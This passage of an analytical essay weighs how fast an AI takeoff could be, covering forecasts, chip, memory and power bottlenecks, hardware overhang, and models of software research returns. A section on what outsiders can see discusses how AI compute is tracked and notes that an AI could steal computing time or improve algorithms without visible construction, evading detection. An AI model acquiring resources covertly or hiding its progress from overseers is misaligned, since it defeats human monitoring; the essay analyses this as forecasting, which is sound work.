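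Loosemore and Goertzel expected later doublings to come faster, as hardware became cheaper and AI helped to improve it. But they counted even a century-long climb as "an explosion of sorts", so they could be right about an explosion even if the takeoff is slow. The AI of 2026 falls between their two cases. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but running one copy takes far less, so a developer with enough computing power to train the model can also run a great many copies.

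### From mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel came to the fast view only in 2026. His June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, described continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, as a huge bottleneck. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it plausible as early as 2027.

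Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, attributes the change to three months of debating the question and watching AI advance in fields where people can check the answers. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI had sped up work at Anthropic.

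Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. Patience and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may be enough to find many such methods.

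The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years before they published it in 2017, because many people had already identified attention, its central technique, as a good way to carry information across long sequences. However, the right combination of techniques is easy to spot in hindsight. The example would be stronger with evidence of how many equally promising combinations would have failed and how much it would have cost to test them.

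The comparison with mathematics is weakest on cost. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply, but the real test of a training method is often a large training run. Critics also argue that researchers must first find a score worth improving. Patel suggests several, including a model's error on text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that advances found on narrow tasks have often spread to others, as the transformer did from translation to images.

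In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will become superhuman at the engineering behind large AI systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models. He and Patel therefore disagree about whether persistent, well-organised search is enough to produce the next major advance. If it is, Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. That would be a fast takeoff, though near the slow end of the range.

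Others have also moved towards early dates. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that, without a deliberate slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode Patel released a week later, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects an AI to train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least among models well short of the best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded, describing full self-improvement as not yet here and not inevitable. These forecasts are mostly about dates, and an early takeoff can still take a long time. Mowshowitz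 takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he worries that some people now overreact by treating it as the baseline.

### What the fast view must show about bottlenecks

A fast takeoff can happen despite bottlenecks, but only if they don't slow progress much until AI is far beyond human ability. On Loosemore and Goertzel's scale, a thousandfold increase within a year means a doubling about every five weeks. If an unavoidable wait for chips or a long training run added three months to each doubling, the same increase would take three and a half years.

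Supporters of the fast view therefore need to show that better software can deliver most of the gains on existing chips. They also need to show that AI researchers could learn enough from the experiments they can run, that useful training data would keep up, and that the research workforce would grow at least as fast as new ideas became harder to find. Patel's evidence from mathematics mainly concerns the supply of ideas. It shows that AI can search very well when checking takes few resources, but leaves open how much that helps when every check uses scarce computing power.

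These conditions are connected, which strengthens the case for a fast transition. An AI that found a substitute for one scarce input would probably be good at finding others, and a more efficient algorithm saves computing power in experiments as well as in training. But a fast transition still requires finding substitutes for every essential input in time.

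## Hardware: cost, building time and secrecy

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, does not believe in fast takeoffs, and the main reason he gives is hardware. He set out his argument in August 2022, while raising money for an AGI company, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*. It has three steps:

1. The first human-level AI will need thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do most AI calculations, just to run.
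2. Nobody can suddenly get hundreds of times as many, because cloud companies have few to spare and data centres take years to build.
3. The AI can't make do with other people's computers, because engineers will have designed it around one type of chip and one type of connection between chips.

If all three steps are right, an AI that reached human level couldn't multiply or enlarge itself within days. Carmack called stories in which an AI escapes onto the internet and instantly takes over other systems "clearly nonsense". He said a million phones might replace a thousand GPUs, but their slow connections could make the AI run at a thousandth of the speed.

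*FAST(HARD) or Slow(soft)AGI takeoff*, a Silverton Consulting blog post about Carmack's interview, claims that an AI couldn't buy its hardware secretly. Carmack's own argument was about cost, delay and the difficulty of moving an AI to other machines. The claim about secrecy needs a separate test, because hardware that is slow to buy could still be easy to hide.

Carmack's idea of a large amount of hardware is out of date. He guessed that thousands of GPUs might run 128 copies of a human-level AI, initially for perhaps $1,000 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. If Carmack meant 4,000 GPUs, that one site could hold 175 of his clusters. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the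 world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. That is enough for 3,750 clusters.

The third step is weaker too. Anthropic runs its models on several makes of chip, and Epoch AI lists the company as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by a rival developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Engineers can evidently move a model from one kind of machine to another, though an AI acting without their help might find it harder.

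Construction time would still delay a takeoff that needed many times the computing power of today's largest sites, but not one that needed only Carmack's hundreds of clusters.

### From chip factory to data centre

How long a developer has to wait depends on how much computing power it wants. In an analysis based on figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time, meaning the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, at different levels of investment:

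| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
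| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In 2026, buyers ran into shortages at almost every stage of the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its best production lines were still short of capacity in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Upgrading a factory is slow partly because the machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Technicians then have to install them and adjust them until few of the chips are faulty.

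TSMC next mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called CoWoS packaging. Ordinary packaging can't provide enough connections between processor and memory, according to Epoch AI. CoWoS capacity was tight in late 2024, eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded, and was short again in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes the pressure on prices. TSMC's output may reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), but packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

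Memory, which is not in the table, became the bottleneck when packaging constraints eased. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 95% of the supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to open, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. By August 2026, manufacturers had already settled much of their 2027 allocation, as Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*. Industry sources cited in Han (2026), *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, said the price of high-bandwidth memory could more than double that year.

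The head of SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, with 2027 the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). His company sells memory, so he has an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts now. Intel's chief executive was a little more hopeful, but he also expected no relief before 2028.

Electricity may take the longest. In July 2026 the turbine maker GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts of gas turbines, up from 100 three months earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Siemens customers were waiting three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Both waits are at or above the top of Epoch's range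 for a power station. But AI companies are only some of the customers in these queues, and those that ordered early will get their turbines sooner.

Data centres are quick to build by comparison. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and SpaceXAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. But they are very expensive. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. Per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling and other overheads, the cost is nearer $30 billion. Deloitte estimates $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site, according to GamesBeat's *RAMageddon*.

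These waits can overlap, so a company that orders memory, turbines and a building on the same day waits only for the slowest of them. Suppliers are also still filling orders from earlier years, so the world's computing power would keep growing if a takeoff began tomorrow. But lead times limit sudden departures from existing plans. An AI that reached human level in 2028 would have whatever hardware people had ordered by then, and it might wait years for much more.

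### Longer waits and bigger budgets

Epoch AI expects longer lead times to slow the growth of computing power. Investors are unlikely to multiply their spending a thousandfold at once, since nobody knows what returns it would bring. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors would rather spend ten times as much and see what the resulting AI earns before deciding on another tenfold increase. But each increase adds roughly a year to the lead time, so they have to wait longer each time to see those earnings.

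Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer lead times. Even the slower path implies average growth of about 50% a year, so hardware would keep expanding during a takeoff.

This forecast could be wrong in several ways, some of which Epoch lists. Investors might be able to use better benchmarks to predict what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. AI might also improve construction plans or direct robots on building sites, in which case a takeoff would shorten the delays that were expected to slow it. Each tenfold increase might add only four months of delay.

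Investors have since become willing to spend much more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion of capital investments in 2025, up 84% on the year before, and are projected to make $600–700 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Fortune reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that sum would pay for about 20 gigawatts of servers, whereas the world's stock of AI chips needed only a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. However, much of the money will probably go on renting computing power rather than building it.

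A company that commits to this much spending does so before it knows what each tenfold step will earn. After studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. Financing could become an obstacle later. In June, Epoch found that five of the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow or use savings.

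More spending does much less to relieve the physical limits on hardware supply. If every developer spends more with the same memory makers, prices rise first, and output catches up when the new factories open.

So far the growth figures show no clear slowdown of the kind Epoch AI predicted. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It grew sixfold in 2023, but that reflected a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

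The forecast could still prove right, because its largest predicted delays come later, when developers need new chip factories. Even the present pace would mean a slow takeoff if hardware were all that mattered, because a thousandfold increase takes about seven and a half years at 2.5-fold a year.

### Hardware overhang

The need for new chips matters less if there is a hardware overhang when human-level AI arrives, meaning that enough chips already exist to immediately run a new, better AI program at large scale. Sandberg and Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, used this idea in a 2010 conference talk, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*.

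They compared two possible histories. In one, software is fairly easy and researchers are waiting for powerful enough computers. The first human-level AI then appears as soon as somebody can afford to run it, probably on one of the largest machines in the world. Little hardware is left to run more copies, so growth is at first limited by how fast people can build computers.

If software is the hard part, computers will become powerful enough for AI and keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find them, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a much faster or larger version. For example, if the price of computing halves every two years and researchers find the ideas 20 years after the hardware was ready, the money that would once have run one copy will run about a thousand.

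Sandberg and Shulman concluded that an early takeoff would be softer than a late one, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. Altman later told Fridman that a slow takeoff is hard to have on long timelines. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?* reports this remark and finds no reason for a link between timelines and takeoff speed, but hardware overhang is one.

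According to this argument, difficulty in developing software before AI reaches human level delays the start of a takeoff, but it also makes the eventual jump larger if chip production continues in the meantime. Software difficulty slows the takeoff itself only if it continues beyond human level. A shortage of chips makes a sudden jump less likely because it leaves less spare hardware.

Carmack's hardware argument is open to the same objection. He was confident that AI calculations would become a thousand times cheaper over the next couple of decades, which would bring his $1,000 an hour down to $1. If human-level AI arrived at the end of that period, the thousands of GPUs he expected to slow it down would be cheap and plentiful.

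The AI of 2026 looks more like the early, hardware-limited case, since chips are scarce and developers spend enormous sums on their best models. By Sandberg and Shulman's reasoning, a takeoff from here should begin softly. But they wrote as if an AI were a program that is finished and then run. Training a model now takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so even a developer that used all its chips for training can run many copies when training ends, which is a kind of overhang.

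### How many copies a training cluster could run

Epoch AI estimates that training SpaceXAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If each chip runs at 30% of that speed in practice, 200,000 H100s would complete the training in about 96 days. Colossus 1 had about that much computing power in February 2025.

Suppose the developer then uses the same 200,000 chips to run the model. The following figures are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements:

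- The model needs 10¹² calculations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word.
- Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as most people talk.
- The chips manage only 10% of their top speed, or 10¹⁴ calculations a second, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

The number of copies is the cluster's total speed divided by what one copy needs:

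copies = (200,000 × 10¹⁴) / (10¹² × 50) = 400,000

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If each token took ten times as many calculations, the cluster could run 40,000 copies. If 128 copies needed 4,000 GPUs, as Carmack guesses, it could run 6,400. But even 6,400 copies working day and night would be comparable to the staff of a large AI company, and the developer would have them without ordering any new chips.

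The number of copies can also rise after training. According to Epoch AI, the price of running an AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall is due to newer chips and perhaps competition, but the part due to better software allows more copies to run on the same machines. Newer hardware is also particularly well suited to running AIs. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by memory and communication between chips as well as raw computing power, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power alone grew 2.6-fold.

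A developer that wanted still more copies could rent chips that other companies had already installed. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading developers. Five large technology companies held about 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Renting on this scale would take hard bargaining, and some of those companies are rivals, but Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 is evidence that rivals make such deals. One developer's computing power can therefore grow much faster than the world's stock of chips, at least until the developer has rented most of what others will rent out.

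Copies that do research take up chips that could otherwise serve paying customers, train the next model or run experiments. Lambert's doubts about finding useful work for hundreds of agents apply much more strongly to 400,000. The overhang guarantees a sudden increase in the number of AI workers, but this may not lead to a sudden increase in discoveries.

### What outsiders can see

Very large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images of cleared land or from local permits, and estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, though clouds sometimes block the view. In the two cases where Epoch knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another figure for comparison, they were within a factor of 1.5.

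The method also works for sites whose owners disclose little. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Analysts can also track chips through company accounts and customs records. Epoch uses such records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

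Epoch AI's map of data centres included 86 sites in September 2026, with only about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is probably in smaller buildings that nobody is trying to hide, but small clusters are also the easiest to conceal. New Carlisle uses about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, Carmack's cluster of 4,000 chips would draw about 6 megawatts, which would hardly stand out among ordinary data centres. The secrecy argument is therefore strong if a leap beyond human level requires a new gigawatt site, but weak if it requires a few thousand chips.

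Outsiders can't tell from satellite images whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or running 400,000 copies of an unreleased model to do AI research. New algorithms are even easier to hide. Carmack expected the code for AGI to run to tens of thousands of lines and fit on a thumb drive, so a thief could steal it but would still need a suitable data centre and a way to educate the AI. Evaluators such as METR get a closer look at some developers, but those developers can redact parts of the evaluators' reports.

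A visible expansion slows down only if someone acts on what they see. Construction takes two years, which would give a government time to restrict chip exports or residents time to vote against a data centre, though either might choose not to. Rival developers are more likely to respond by building something bigger. Since August 2024, Amazon and Anthropic, Microsoft, and Meta have each held the record for the largest AI data centre, and the record has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. This expansion was public, and the publicity may even have encouraged the race.

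The hardware argument is weakest if an AI can improve without new hardware. Like Yudkowsky, Silverton Consulting suggests that an AI short of chips could steal computing time or make its own algorithms more efficient. Better algorithms would be harder to detect than theft. At New Carlisle's prices, expanding a cluster of 200,000 H100s tenfold would cost about $90 billion and require another 2.8 gigawatts of power. The developer would have to wait for memory and turbines, and analysts would see the buildings go up. An algorithm that did the same work with a tenth of the calculations would provide the same gain on the existing chips, without hardware orders or construction visible to satellites. Hardware limits can stretch a takeoff over years only if algorithmic improvements of that size are slow to find, or run out before AI is far beyond human level.

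## Software: whether improvements get harder to find

Sandberg's list of limits on self-improving AI included the complexity of software. Someone who expects it to slow a takeoff may mean any of three things:

- AI programs are so intricate that even a clever AI would struggle to redesign itself.
- Each improvement is harder to find than the last.
- Some problems are intractable for any intelligence, so extra intelligence soon stops helping.

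The complexity of AI software is a weak reason to expect a slow takeoff, because the algorithms behind leading models have changed less than their results suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. The newer model uses different versions of several components, but the two algorithms don't look very different. Nobody fully understands the billions of numbers in a trained model, but developers improve models by changing the training method or the data and training again, rather than by rewriting those numbers one at a time. An AI could improve models the same way.

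### Intractable problems

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities have 181,440 possible round trips, and twenty have about 61 quadrillion. Some methods are faster than checking every trip, but nobody has found an exact one that avoids a steep rise in the work as cities are added.

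Years before he estimated the strength of the feedback loop, Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a sudden takeoff. In an essay quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he supposed that the work of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could do twice as much work, enough to design a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as the designers. That mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

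Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replies that the AI could copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent. Naam's model makes more sense as a claim about diminishing returns, in which each extra unit of intelligence takes more computing than the last. An AI could respond by getting more computing power.

The broader argument is that most important problems are hard in this technical sense, so the best solver can handle only slightly bigger problems than its rivals, gains only slightly more, and has little long-term effect. Gwern disputes every step. The theory's most discouraging results concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, and people usually need only approximate answers or solutions to easier cases. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Naam's main example was protein folding, but AlphaFold 2 can predict the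 shapes of many proteins without solving every conceivable case.

Small advantages can also have large consequences. Gwern calculated that the chess program Komodo, as of 2016, would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess and Go are computationally hard in the same sense as problems in mathematics, and AI beats everyone at both. This counts against the argument by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, that people who work on such problems will never run out of work.

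Gwern's reply refutes the claim that AI must stay close to human ability, but it doesn't show that AI could far surpass that level quickly. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and Gwern is confident that each extra neuron brought less benefit than the one before. The extra neurons still let humans reshape the planet, but evolution took millions of years to add them. How long AI would take depends on how quickly it becomes harder to improve, which can't be determined from complexity theory.

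### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to explain the effect of rising difficulty. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and the four researchers who follow need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the number of papers instead rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In principle, infinitely many such doublings would fit into eight months, so a physical limit or something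 else outside the model would have to stop them.

Software improvements get harder to find whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, and slows down if it doesn't. Researchers express this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

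The condition for acceleration follows from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The difficulty parameter, β, reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always improves software by the same percentage, and the higher it is, the more effort each further 1% improvement takes.

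In this model, r is λ/β. When research effort grows at a steady rate, software settles into growing λ/β times as fast.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. Replacing R with A, and dividing by A to get a percentage growth rate, gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

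If λ is greater than β, so r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential at a constant rate. If r is below 1, growth slows.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or 2^(1−r) times if β is 1. With a first doubling of six months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
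|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 21 months | 121 months |

Setting β at 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it makes λ equal to r. If r is 1.2, doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the speed of progress, which is hard to believe. Eth and Davidson in effect set λ at 1 and let β vary. On that basis, the ten doublings take about 38, 60 and 148 months, a similar pattern.

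Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In this example even an accelerating takeoff takes almost three years to get that far, because the first doubling is slow. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when people did the research. Their rough guess is that full automation would cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about 6 months when r is 1.2, 10 months when it is 1 and 20 months when it is 0.8.

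An r below 1 does not guarantee a slow takeoff. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would still improve about thirtyfold in slightly under a year. Progress would be slowing by then, but AI might already be far more capable than institutions could handle. A software-driven takeoff would last many years only if r were low and the initial speed-up were modest.

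### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error with less data | 1.6 |
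| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

The estimate for image recognition carries the most weight because the field is closest to modern AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to represent research effort. The estimate of r ranged from 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile), so even here it is unclear whether r is above 1.

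Eth and Davidson also made a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise being especially cautious about this figure.

They then raised their estimate for AI. They thought r might double because better training methods combine with later improvements, such as fine-tuning and tools that let a model think faster. It might double again because of new abilities that don't show up as greater efficiency. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips for experiments. These adjustments are educated guesses large enough to change the answer.

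The result also depends heavily on how researchers measure effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures for language models. Their central estimate of r was about 1.9 when they counted published papers, but just under 1 when they combined the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power.

Neither measure captures all the research that contributes to a language model. For example, transformers use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, but a count of papers about language leaves that work out. OpenAI's staff figures omit the academics whose ideas the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

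How fast software has improved is just as uncertain. Epoch AI guesses that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Some earlier estimates of r assumed threefold, and using tenfold instead would roughly double r if research effort stayed the same.

However, some of this progress may not have come from new ideas. Some algorithms are more useful in larger training runs. In one experiment with a small training run, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced. In a run with thirty times as much computing power, it was 26 times as efficient. Developers who used more computing power every year would therefore have seen efficiency rise without anyone inventing anything. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would end,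 so r could be lower than estimated from the historical figures.

Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what any software can do on a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason the limit should be just above human level. They expect developers to train the first AI able to automate AI research with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

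They add that the sooner such an AI arrives, the less of this room people will have used up, so r is more likely to still be above 1. By this argument, an early takeoff is more likely to be fast, whereas Sandberg and Shulman concluded that it would be softer because there would be fewer spare chips.

### Tasks only humans can do

Using a single value of r assumes that research is one pool of effort, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His October 2026 paper divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A fixed number of humans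 have to do the remaining tasks.

The human tasks matter because research tasks depend on one another. Any amount of finished code may be useless if nobody has decided what to test. The model represents this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. If AI labour were unlimited, the most research that a company could do would be:

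maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is what the human researchers could do alone, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. The ceiling is then about six times L if humans still have to do half the tasks, and about 370 times L if they have to do a tenth. With a σ of 0, the ceiling would be only ten times L if humans had to do a tenth of the tasks, as under Amdahl's law.

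An explosion in this model requires two kinds of returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

A 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ%. Efficiency returns are the r of the simpler model, applied to the cost of running AI rather than training it. Capability returns, the new part of the condition, are the number of times the ceiling on research doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

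If only efficiency improves quickly, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but still has to wait for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves quickly, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same computing power across them, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. The lower of the two returns eventually limits how fast progress can go. Progress can accelerate while humans still do some of the tasks, as long as their share keeps shrinking fast enough.

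Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by comparing growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. By this estimate, efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The estimate of capability returns uses METR's measure of how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI can complete half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software rather than computing power. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needed humans. This puts capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

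The evidence for that 60% is weak, because it comes from the lengths of just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses a value from a model of the wider economy. With his most pessimistic figure for task lengths, capability returns would fall to about 1.4, and a σ of 0 would lower them by about as much. If both were true, the returns would be about 0.5, and the human tasks would prevent an explosion.

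Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range, and 49% met both conditions. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

Even the efficiency estimate is an average of conflicting studies. Tadepalli gives most weight to a study based on the falling price of running AI models, which would put efficiency returns at about 1.4 if used alone. Another study, which leaves out improvements that depend on the scale of training, would put them at about 0.1. If the second figure is closer to what AI could achieve on fixed chips, software-driven progress would slow down sharply. Because the studies differ so much, an average of almost exactly 1 is weak evidence that the true value is near 1.

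The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments and assumes that humans will always do some of the tasks. If AI could do all the research, the human ceiling would disappear, and Tadepalli says a different model would be needed.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. Jones's model describes economies whose research workforce grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply the AI research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. The formula sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many top researchers couldn't do that in five minutes. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend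 on earlier ones.

AI systems doing research may also duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do. Copies of one model may all think of the same idea because they don't have the varied educations and hunches that people have. That would make λ, and therefore r, lower than they were for human teams. Developers could reduce the problem by using different models or giving each copy different information, but the historical data can't show how well this would work.

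Better AI could raise r instead, because AI researchers would become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Most models treat greater intelligence as if it were greater numbers. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Similarly, an AI much better than any human scientist might find things that no number of human scientists would find in the same time. But if researchers measured progress in intelligence instead of efficiency, they might find it had been much slower, which would lower r.

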